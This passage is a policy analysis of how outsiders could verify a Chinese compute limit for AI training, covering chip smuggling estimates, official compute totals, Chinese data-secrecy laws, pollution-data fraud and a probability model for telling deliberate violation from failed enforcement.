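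To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch had to guess what share is discovered. It chose a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single discovery can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's separate median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest recent figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the H100's power use, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though the count may include chips that arrived in 2026.

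Customs data offer a partial check because two countries record the same shipment. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Legitimate trade can also produce mismatches, for example when goods pass through a third port and the exporter records that port as the destination. Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, the figures don't identify the buyers.

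Chinese documents sometimes reveal which AI projects rely on restricted chips. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. The projects in these documents rely on restricted Nvidia processors and are worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in total, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The buyers include ventures backed by local governments, regional cloud data centers, state-owned engineering groups and universities.

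The total combines completed installations with signed contracts and investments still being planned, so it doesn't measure how many chips are in use. Some of the planned projects may never get their chips. Even if all $3.2 billion went on chips at $30,000 each, it would buy only about 107,000, a sixth of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. It would buy fewer at the higher prices charged on the black market.

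The documents do give details of purchases far too small for satellites to detect. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation involving a former Megaspeed executive, traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips, which would need two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace chips to universities and through neighbouring countries.

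These buyers left public records partly because they had little reason to hide their purchases. American law restricts exporting the chips to China, but selling them there is legal, so a university can advertise for H200s in a public tender. If China limited compute, anyone exceeding the limit would be breaking Chinese law and would presumably stop publishing tenders. The documents are therefore much better evidence about export controls than they would be about a limit that Beijing had agreed to.

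Finished models can also contain evidence of the chips used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, in Chinese AI models. Such traces could reveal the use of restricted chips at a site of any size, but only after a developer releases the model. They also do not show that the chips were in China, since Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad.

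### Comparing outside counts with Beijing's

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China. Beijing reported a total of 1.88 million PFLOPS for March 2026, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The two figures measure different things, so the gap of about 760,000 doesn't necessarily mean that China has chips outsiders can't find.

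The Epoch figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. By ChinaTalk's estimate, China had bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips alone, so a count of all its chips would be much higher than 1.12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, while the official Chinese total appears to use 16-bit. This makes little difference because most of these chips, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit.

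The dates matter more, because Epoch's estimate appears to run to the end of 2025, when the official total was 1.59 million. Using that total narrows the gap by 290,000. Epoch's count also leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists only one Chinese chipmaker, Huawei. ChinaTalk's estimates for the other Chinese makers, such as Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, total about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

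| End of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Epoch's count for China | 1.12 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers, from ChinaTalk | 0.20 |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch's median | 0.66 |
| **Outside total** | **1.98** |
| **Official total** | **1.59** |

The gap has now reversed, and the outside estimate is about 390,000 higher than the official total. The outside estimate ranges from 1.6 million to 2.9 million depending on how much smuggling is assumed, and the official figure is just below that range. Owners of smuggled chips may not have reported them. The official total probably also leaves out most military computing, and some chips that Epoch counts as sold may not have been installed yet or may have worn out. Epoch's estimate of smuggling may also be too high.

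None of the original gap of 760,000 is clear evidence of a real disagreement, but the comparison doesn't confirm the official total either. For instance, companies could have inflated the total without lying, because Nvidia advertises a top speed for the H100 that is about twice what the chip can reach on ordinary calculations. A company that copied the advertised number into its return would report about twice its real capacity. The estimate for smuggling alone has a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so Beijing's figure could be wrong by several hundred thousand without outsiders being able to tell.

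Two other comparisons cause confusion. ChinaTalk's headline estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is far above the official total because it includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without those, it is 1.8 million. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compares the official total with China's entries in the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses more demanding 64-bit calculations, and by that standard the official total would fall from 1,882 exaflops to between 120 and 230 (an exaflop is 1,000 PFLOPS). The ranking also omits most AI data centers, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines.

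Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a recent estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, that about 10 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in China. That is nearly double the 5.5 percent in the ownership data, possibly because Chinese customs officers record some servers that American law bars from China.

Even from an accurate national total, a government could not tell where the chips are. By the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies, but had located data centers holding only 15 percent of the total. Its survey focused on large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. For China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on AI clusters as a lower bound, and it left China out of a chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

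### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, foreign governments may be able to learn more about it, and Beijing has less control, than if the company trained it in China. The data center is under Malaysian law, its chips usually come from Nvidia, and its owner may be an American cloud company that has a contract and billing records for every customer. China's census and monitoring platforms don't cover data centers abroad. Beijing could still order Alibaba or ByteDance to cancel a lease, because it has power over their headquarters, but it cannot send officials into the data center.

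ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than it attributes to Chinese chipmakers, smuggling or legal purchases. The largest known project is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

ChinaTalk doubts that companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of communication delays. Such delays would seriously hinder a single run spread across several countries, but not one inside a large cluster in Johor. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said that new American restrictions on renting would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). So at least one leading developer appears to depend on chips abroad for training.

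The wide range also shows that Washington had made little use of its better position. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but ChinaTalk was still calling for such a rule in 2026.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export controls (BIS, 2026). Data centers need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires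 a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Qualifying American buyers are exempt, but the exporter must report their purchases.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain kinds of access at 12 million TPP, a measure of speed that American export rules use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. On paper, Washington can now demand information about Chinese computing operations in Johor that are less than a tenth of the size at which satellites become reliable in Inner Mongolia. A licence application still wouldn't show what the customer trained, although the data center's owner could record how many chips each customer used and for how long.

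The rule may also reduce how much Chinese computing Washington can observe. It is meant to deny Chinese companies the chips, and companies that lose access abroad will look for capacity at home. Lau expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. Their training would then move to data centers that only Beijing can inspect and run on chips that no foreign company sold.

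## How central control changes the evidence available to outsiders

If American export rules push Chinese developers to return to data centers in China, foreign governments will depend more on evidence that passes through the Chinese state. Central control can make this evidence better or worse.

| What Beijing controls | How this could help outsiders | How it could hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Where data centers go | There are fewer and larger sites to watch | An undeclared cluster can sit among many declared ones |
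| How operators keep records | Every site reports the same items in the same format | One author can alter every copy |
| Whether operators cooperate | One order can open every site | One order can close every site |
| Who else may investigate | – | Few reporters, lawyers or campaigners can contradict the official account |

The concentration of sites already helps outsiders, because they can monitor a computing hub by satellite without permission. By Beijing's March count, at most 380,000 H100-equivalents were outside the eight hubs. But a hub is also a good place to hide a cluster, because an extra hall in a fast-growing hub such as Qingyang would attract less suspicion than the same hall in open countryside.

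The other two benefits depend on Beijing's cooperation. If Beijing shared the national ledger it ordered in January 2026, foreign analysts could compare every site on the same terms and look for anomalies, such as a data center with 20 MW of power that reports only 5,000 chips. Washington has no such ledger and would probably need a new law or emergency powers to make every American company report. Companies could challenge either in court.

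Beijing may also have more trouble getting its orders carried out than the table implies. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that Chinese local governments and technology companies act as regulators alongside the central government, and that companies exploit differences between localities. An order to open every site would pass through officials who have subsidised some of them.

Central control makes verification harder for outsiders mainly because records are no longer independent of each other. Suppose a hidden cluster has a one-in-five chance of escaping notice in any single set of records. If separate bodies keep the records of electricity, construction and chip sales, and none of them helps hide the cluster, it has a 0.8 percent chance of escaping notice in all three. If one government can edit all three, checking more records barely helps.

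Independent witnesses could make up for some of this, but China has few of them. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists since 2012. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a proposed national cyber identification system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People can still complain online about scams or jobs lost to AI, but a reporter would have much less freedom to investigate what a particular data center was being used to train.

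### Records that are honest toward Beijing

Automatic monitoring can fix some problems with locally reported data, as China's air pollution readings show. City environmental bureaus used to collect the readings themselves and send them to Beijing, which judged local leaders partly on the results. From 2012, the central government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent it readings in real time.

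*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used this change to test whether the cities had been lying. The study compared the pollution reported by 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city automated its monitoring. Actual pollution should not jump on that day, so a jump in the reports would suggest that the earlier ones were too low. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35 percent of the average after automation.

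Several checks support this interpretation. Cities kept the same equipment for measuring PM10, so new sensors cannot explain the jump. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did monitors at US diplomatic posts in five cities. Reported sulphur dioxide did not rise significantly either. Officials cheating to improve their scores would have had little reason to falsify it, because PM10 determined a city's pollution index more than 90 percent of the time.

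The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. Many cities switched to automated monitoring on 1 January, when winter pollution is high, and others may have chosen a date that would hide past cheating. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for season and weather, and separately examined cities that switched on their official deadline. They estimated a jump of 28 micrograms in the first wave of cities and 65 in the second. Another 49 cities had stopped reporting for more than two months before the switch, which prevented a clean comparison. Of the 74 cities with good enough data to test individually, 33 showed a statistically significant increase. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

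Automating air pollution monitoring made cheating harder but did not end it. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an obtained the key to an automated station and stuffed cotton yarn into its samplers, according to a court summary published by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. One evening the station's PM10 reading fell by 41 percent in three hours, while readings at nearby stations rose by 14 percent on average. The national monitoring center noticed the low figures during an audit, and a court sent five people to prison. One official told the court that performance reviews tied to pollution readings had put him under "immense pressure", according to Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017).

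Other cheating may have escaped Beijing's notice. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly readings from Chinese stations with those from US diplomatic posts in five cities between January 2015 and June 2017. They counted the hours when the usual relationship between the two did not hold. Chance would have produced about 1,012 such hours out of 101,245, but they found 1,390. In two-thirds of these, the Chinese readings were unusually low, and this happened more often when the air was very dirty. The same method found no excess in Taiwan or Shanghai.

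This evidence is weaker than the jump when monitoring was automated, because it rests on fewer than 400 extra hours in two and a half years and because the Chinese stations were spread across each city while each American monitor stood in one place. Two earlier studies had found that the misreporting stopped after the reforms. Turiel and Kaufmann could run the test only because the United States had its own monitors in China. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing its readings in 2008. The American readings also made the Chinese public doubt the official figures, and the Chinese government reformed its monitoring partly to regain trust.

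No foreign government has anything inside a Chinese data center comparable to the air pollution monitor at the US embassy in Beijing. China barred a popular app from showing the embassy's data before a summit in 2014, according to eNCA's *US embassies end pollution data popular in China and India*, but the readings continued until Washington stopped publishing them to save money. CBS News reported that the last one from Beijing appeared on 4 March 2025.

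The findings suggest that automatic feeds should give Beijing better compute figures than the stamped paper forms of the 2025 census. Cities and companies that want subsidies now have a reason to exaggerate their compute, but under a limit, any cheating would probably shift to underreporting by owners who exceed it.

Beijing would need a different way to catch operators who falsify their feeds. The Xi'an officials were caught because their stations' readings didn't match those of neighbouring stations, which sample the same air. Two neighbouring data centers can have completely different workloads, so a quiet cluster next to a busy one is not evidence of tampering. The monitoring agencies would have to compare each feed with data the operator does not control, such as the power company's meter readings.

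Factories are a closer parallel to data centers than city air stations are, because a factory runs both the equipment and the monitor attached to it. In 2015, officials in Henan province became suspicious of a company whose automatic monitor had shown sulphur dioxide at a constant 20 milligrams per cubic metre for a long time. Their own measurements were between 100 and 200, according to the Shanghai Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *MEP investigates into environmental monitoring data fraud* (2015). A data center operator could likewise send false readings, and someone would have to visit the site to find out.

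### Records that are honest toward outsiders

Even if all of this worked and Beijing knew exactly how much compute every Chinese company had, other governments would see only the figures it released. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) studies national governments that report on their own performance, with no higher authority to catch false figures.

Martinez compared countries' official economic growth with changes in their night-time lights, measured by satellite. Lights tend to increase as an economy grows, and governments can't easily fake them. For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments reported more growth than democratic ones. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. The gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate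 or faced fewer constraints.

One weakness of the method is that lights may track growth differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration. A country that builds factories, for example, may light up less than one that builds suburbs. Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022) found that the strength of the link between lights and economic activity ranged from 1.36 to 1.81 across groups of developing countries, and that the accuracy of the light data also varied by country. In a 2018 draft, Martinez tested for differences in economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity, and concluded that they could not explain the pattern. But the draft put the exaggeration at 15 to 30 percent, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method.

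The 35 percent figure is an average for many countries, so it doesn't show that China exaggerates by that much. A 2017 study by Hunter Clark and two other economists used night lights to assess China's growth and found that it may have been higher than the official figures.

For verification, the more useful finding is that authoritarian governments inflate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check, but not figures that others can check, such as international trade. Martinez explained this in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*.

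Foreign governments should trust a Chinese declaration of imported Nvidia chips more than one of Huawei chips, because they can check the imports against foreign sales records. As Chinese chips replace imports, governments would be able to check less of China's declared total this way. An agreement could partly compensate by asking Beijing to declare things that satellites can check, such as the location, power capacity and cooling equipment of each site. Beijing would take a much bigger risk by misreporting its cooling towers than its chips, because satellite images could expose the false figure.

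Neither study shows that Beijing has falsified its compute total, and the outside estimates are too rough to settle the matter.

### What an operator could show a foreign inspector

The logs of a training run would contain most of what a foreign inspector needs to work out the size of the run. If an inspector asked a data center operator in Inner Mongolia for these logs and the operator handed them over without official approval, three Chinese laws could apply.

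Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body unless the "competent authorities" approve. The ban would probably cover giving data to an agent enforcing American export controls. It might not cover giving data to an inspector from a new international agency, since the agency would be neither a court nor a law enforcement body. A data center operator seeking approval might not know whom to ask, because the law does not identify the competent authorities (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

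An operator that gave the logs to a foreign enforcement body without approval could face a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences were serious, the fine could rise to 5 million yuan and the operator could lose its business licence. Companies that refuse data to China's own security agencies face a lower maximum fine of 500,000 yuan under the same law. Separate rules cover the export of "important data" to any recipient, with fines of up to 10 million yuan. Military data fall under separate Central Military Commission rules.

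Article 36 also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Beijing could therefore sign a compute agreement that names an authority, lists the records that inspectors may see and approves their release in advance, without repealing any law.

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) would worry the operator's staff more, because it can apply to them personally. It extends espionage beyond state secrets to any "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", without defining those interests. NCSC (2023), the American counterintelligence center, warned that almost any data could qualify. That is a rival government's reading, and the law applies only if someone steals the material, pries it out, or buys or provides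 it illegally. An approved inspection of the operator's logs should not count as espionage, but an engineer who sent the same logs to a foreign embassy would be in serious danger.

Even if the engineer's conduct was not a crime, state security officers could impose up to 15 days' detention and a fine under penalties set by the National People's Congress. They could also stop a suspect from leaving China, including a foreign inspector without immunity. Wang reports that China barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm.

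Under the revised State Secrets Law, which took effect in May 2024, training logs are state secrets only if officials have classified them. Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters vital to national security and interests that officials have identified through legal procedures and restricted to a limited group for a set time. NPC Observer's comparison in *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows that the 2010 definition was much the same. An ordinary company's training logs would probably not qualify unless the customer was a military or security body.

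Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* notes that regulators will now watch for data that become state secrets when combined. The national ledger, which lists every AI data center in China with its chips and power supply, is an obvious candidate for classification, even if each entry is harmless. A foreign government would want this document most, because inspectors need a complete list of declared sites to recognize an undeclared one.

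The revised law also introduces protection for "work secrets", information officials handle in their jobs that is not a state secret but could do harm if disclosed. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that these rules mainly bind government bodies and that the idea dates from a 2005 law on civil servants. If so, they would matter little to the operator but could stop an official from discussing the operator's file. The Chinese State Council's detailed rules for applying the revised law followed in September 2024.

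These laws close the routes by which foreign governments might learn about a data center without Beijing's permission, such as through a cooperative manager, a worried engineer or a talkative official. Beijing could still open a data center to foreign inspectors if it wanted to. Enforcement is evidently incomplete, since Chinese institutions have kept publishing tenders for restricted Nvidia chips, but those tenders don't show China breaking a promise of its own.

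### Traces of a secret project in the United States

The American government has less control over its companies than China's does, and it publishes no national compute total either. A Chinese analyst checking American compliance would have to assemble one from scattered sources. Listed companies report their spending to shareholders, local governments issue building and pollution permits, and lawsuits make internal documents public.

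These sources can reveal a lot about a private data center. xAI installed gas turbines to power its large cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2025 an environmental law group hired an aircraft with a thermal camera and counted more than 30 turbines giving off heat, though xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The group did not need Washington's approval for the flight, and it published the images. State security would probably investigate a Chinese group that tried the same thing over a hub in Inner Mongolia.

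American permits can also reveal sites that satellites miss. Many data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and these often need an air pollution permit even at sites well below 10 MW. The system has gaps because developers often work through shell companies and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Still, an American company would struggle to run a large undeclared site for long without leaving some public record.

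A secret government project is harder for outsiders to assess. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, built a data center in Utah between 2011 and 2014. The building was never secret, because Congress had to fund it and contractors had to bid for the work. Reporters knew that it would use about 65 megawatts, and a Salt Lake City newspaper later obtained its water bills from the local council. With that much power, a data center today could hold about 65,000 H100s and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. But neither the budgets nor the water bills showed what the agency's computers were doing.

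A government can also shut off some of these sources. In 1994, former workers at the secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste there. U.S. government lawyers argued that a trial would expose state secrets, President Clinton exempted the base from having to publish environmental information, and the courts dismissed the case. The lawsuit did force the government to acknowledge having a site near Groom Lake, which it had long avoided doing, but the workers never learned which substances they had inhaled.

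A secret project's purpose is most likely to come out through a leak, which can take years. The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. *USA Today* reported the programme in 2006, and the government confirmed it only in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order. A six-week training run would be over long before a leak that slow. The risk of later exposure might still deter a US president, particularly if hundreds of people had to know about the project, but Beijing could not rely on leaks to reveal a breach in time.

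Without building anything, Washington could pay an AI company to carry out a classified run on 50,000 chips at a campus that already holds several times as many. The run would require no new permit, and the payment could go unnoticed in the company's total revenue. Only the people working on the run would know about it, and they would face prosecution for talking. China could do the same at the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. American openness would thus give Beijing a fairly good picture of where the large U.S. data centers are, and satellites can give Washington part of the same picture for China. But this information would not help either government much in detecting a secret run inside a known data center.

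## Telling deliberate violation from failed enforcement

If American analysts found a forbidden training run in Inner Mongolia, they would next have to work out whether Beijing was behind it or a company had deceived Beijing, because the two cases call for nearly opposite responses.

If a company built the site in secret, Washington should tell Beijing everything it knows, including where the chips came from and which clue revealed the site. Chinese police could then close the site and look for the same clue elsewhere. If Beijing was slow to act, other governments could press it, as they did after scientists traced emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, to eastern China. But if Beijing had ordered the run, it would learn from the same briefing how to hide the next one. Washington would instead have to consider penalties or leaving the agreement.

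The political scientist Putnam (1988) called the two kinds of breach voluntary and involuntary defection. A government defects involuntarily when it makes a promise but can't get the people it depends on at home to go along. For example, American trade negotiators once agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused. Groups outside a legislature can also block an agreement. Labour unions can undermine an austerity programme their government has agreed with foreign lenders, and Chinese provinces or AI companies could similarly undermine a compute limit.

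Putnam warned that outsiders may struggle to tell deliberate violation from failed enforcement, partly because a leader who cheats has an incentive to claim that somebody disobeyed. Central control makes this excuse less believable. A weak government could plausibly say that it did not know about a 30 MW data center, but Beijing has built a national platform to track such facilities.

### A model with four probabilities

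A short calculation shows what outsiders should believe after they search for violations. It needs four probabilities:

- s, the chance that the leaders choose to violate the limit
- e, the chance that enforcement fails when they don't
- d_s, the chance that a search finds a deliberate violation
- d_e, the chance that a search finds a failure of enforcement

A deliberate violation by China's leaders is probably harder to find than a violation by a company. The Chinese authorities are looking for company violations too, and an engineer can report one to them without risking an espionage charge, but the same authorities help to hide a violation by the leaders.

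A state can also hide things that a company can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more than that, so a government might power a large site without using the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten set a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster at the number of chips that nobody can trace to an owner, which they think is around a million worldwide. That ceiling is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could complete the example run in three days.

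The two cases below use invented numbers. Under weak control, s = 0.2, e = 0.3, d_s = 0.5 and d_e = 0.7. Under strong control, companies and officials disobey less often (e = 0.05), but the state is better at concealing its own projects (d_s = 0.3), while s and d_e stay the same. The results are counts out of 1,000 imaginary agreements.

| Outcome | Formula | Weak control | Strong control |
|---|---|---|---|
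| Deliberate violation, found | s × d_s | 100 | 60 |
| Deliberate violation, missed | s × (1 − d_s) | 100 | 140 |
| Failed enforcement, found | (1 − s) × e × d_e | 168 | 28 |
| Failed enforcement, missed | (1 − s) × e × (1 − d_e) | 72 | 12 |
| No violation | (1 − s) × (1 − e) | 560 | 760 |

Under weak control, 440 of the 1,000 agreements involve a violation, so the chance of a violation is 44 percent before anyone searches. The search misses the violation in 172 of those agreements. Adding the 560 agreements without a violation, it finds nothing in 732. The chance of a violation after a search that finds nothing is therefore 172 out of 732, or 23 percent. If the search finds a violation, the chance that it was deliberate is 100 out of 268, or 37 percent.

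In general, the two results are

chance of a violation after an empty search = missed violations ÷ (missed violations + no violation)

chance that a discovered violation was deliberate = (s × d_s) ÷ (s × d_s + (1 − s) × e × d_e).

Under strong control, the chance of a violation is 24 percent before the search and 17 percent if the search finds nothing. If the search finds a violation, there is a 68 percent chance that the leaders were responsible. A government that considered wrongly blaming the leaders as bad as wrongly excusing them would therefore treat the violation as deliberate. Under weaker control, it would treat a violation as failed enforcement, even if it trusted the leaders just as much.

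A search that finds nothing is more reassuring under strong control. But 140 of the 152 violations that the search missed are deliberate, and better control over companies cannot prevent those. The chance that the search missed a secret state project is 15 percent, slightly higher than the 14 percent under weak control.

Under strong control, improving foreign detection could reduce the remaining doubt more than improving Beijing's enforcement. The doubt would fall from 17 to 15 percent if Beijing made its companies obey perfectly, and to 13 percent if foreign governments could find half of all deliberate violations instead of 30 percent.

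### Changing the leaders' intentions

Everything else in the model depends on s, which is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate.

| Chance that leaders choose to violate (s) | Violation after an empty search: weak / strong control | Discovered violation was deliberate: weak / strong control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% / 5% | 11% / 31% |
| 20% | 23% / 17% | 37% / 68% |
| 50% | 46% / 43% | 70% / 90% |

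Strong control is very valuable when outsiders mostly trust the leaders, because disobedient companies are then the main worry. Its advantage over weak control almost disappears when s reaches 50 percent, and above 83 percent, a search that finds nothing is less reassuring under strong control than under weak. A discovered breach is more likely than not to be deliberate once s passes 30 percent under weak control, or 10 percent under strong control.

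These comparisons assume that the leaders have the same intentions in both cases, which favors strong control. Leaders who know they can hide a project well may be more tempted to start one. If better concealment raised s from 20 to 28 percent, the doubt after a search that finds nothing would return to 23 percent, eliminating the whole benefit of stronger enforcement.

### Leaders who plan to cheat

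*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026), published by an American think tank, in effect puts s close to 1. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants an AI agreement because American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party's "members will ensure that such regulations are not obeyed in China". They also think China, which is behind in AI models and chips, would gain from slowing everyone else down. Instead of an agreement, they want Washington to restrict China's access to chips. If s were 90 percent, the chance of a violation after an empty search would be 87 percent in both cases, so searching would hardly be worthwhile.

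Their evidence about China's intentions is mostly indirect. They cite China's record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an American AI model against about thirty targets. Months earlier, China's premier had proposed a new international organisation for AI. The campaign is a good reason not to take diplomatic language at face value, but China had not promised to stop spying, so it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would keep a promise on compute.

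Dodge and Hochberg also compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. The Soviet comparison is partly convincing, since the secret biological weapons programme shows that leaders with firm control can cheat on a huge scale. The Versailles comparison is weaker because, as Dodge and Hochberg say themselves, the other countries knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond. Neither better verification nor a correct judgment of German intentions would have helped.

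Being behind in AI could also give China a reason to comply. If a limit holds back the American leaders more than it holds back Chinese companies, Beijing would risk losing that advantage by cheating, because Washington could find out and withdraw. The risk of discovery grows with time. If each yearly search had a 30 percent chance of finding a secret project, and the searches were independent, the chance of discovery within four years would be 76 percent. This would deter a permanent secret programme more than a single three-month run, which would have to go undetected only once.

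Their case against inspections is also in tension with their support for export controls. They say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, but export controls also require someone to find out where chips go and who uses them. They admit that hardware is the most visible part of AI and that some of it gets past current controls.

Some evidence points to a lower s. In 2025 a group of Chinese institutions created the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a victory for Chinese specialists who had long warned of catastrophic AI risks, but left open how much influence the body would have at home. If the leadership came to share those fears, it would have its own reasons to respect a limit. But only a handful of people would decide whether to start a secret project, and the association's existence is weak evidence of what they think.

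### Officials and companies that disobey

The essay *Local detours on a narrow path* considers how a treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI would work in China. It predicts that much of the trouble would come from below the national leadership, and describes several ways a limit could fail even if leaders sincerely wanted to enforce it. Regulators could give in to pressure and underreport a training run. Local officials could delay inspections to protect a company that brings their city investment and prestige. A company could also split a large run into several smaller ones, each below the threshold, and merge the resulting models.

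Relying on local officials to enforce a limit creates a standard principal–agent problem, in which one party gives a task to another that has different goals. Beijing may want the limit, but it has long rewarded local leaders for economic growth. Anhui province, for example, has strongly backed the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has strongly backed cloud data centers. An official who reported a breach at a favored company could lose the investment and be blamed for missing the problem earlier.

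The essay's best evidence comes from air pollution. Officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This fits the jump in reported pollution when Chinese cities automated their monitoring stations. But the essay adds that this changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The chance that enforcement fails therefore depends partly on how much the leaders care, so e is not entirely separate from s.

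The essay's business examples are less convincing. In 2020, regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulation. The essay correctly presents the regulator as lacking independence, but the pressure came from the central government. Stopping one of the country's most powerful companies on Beijing's orders is evidence of strong enforcement. The shopping company Pinduoduo, which built apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, is a better example of a company breaking rules for profit. However, a few programmers can write malware, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of chips and a building to house them.

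Splitting a training run would be easier to hide. An agreement could count all of a model's training towards the threshold, but officials would then need the developer's logs to add it up.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) is more optimistic about large companies. Scher describes established developers, including DeepSeek, as generally law-abiding, and guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

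### The Bitcoin ban

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to AI compute than air pollution is, because miners also fill buildings with specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The NDRC, China's planning agency, banned mining in 2021. China's share of world mining appeared to fall to zero that July but was back to about a fifth by the end of the year, according to Cambridge University data in South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.

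The July figure of zero was probably wrong. It relied on location data from mining pools, the groups through which miners combine their work, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* judges it likely that many miners continued in secret and used foreign proxy services to hide their locations. Taking the figure as proof that the ban had worked would have been a serious mistake.

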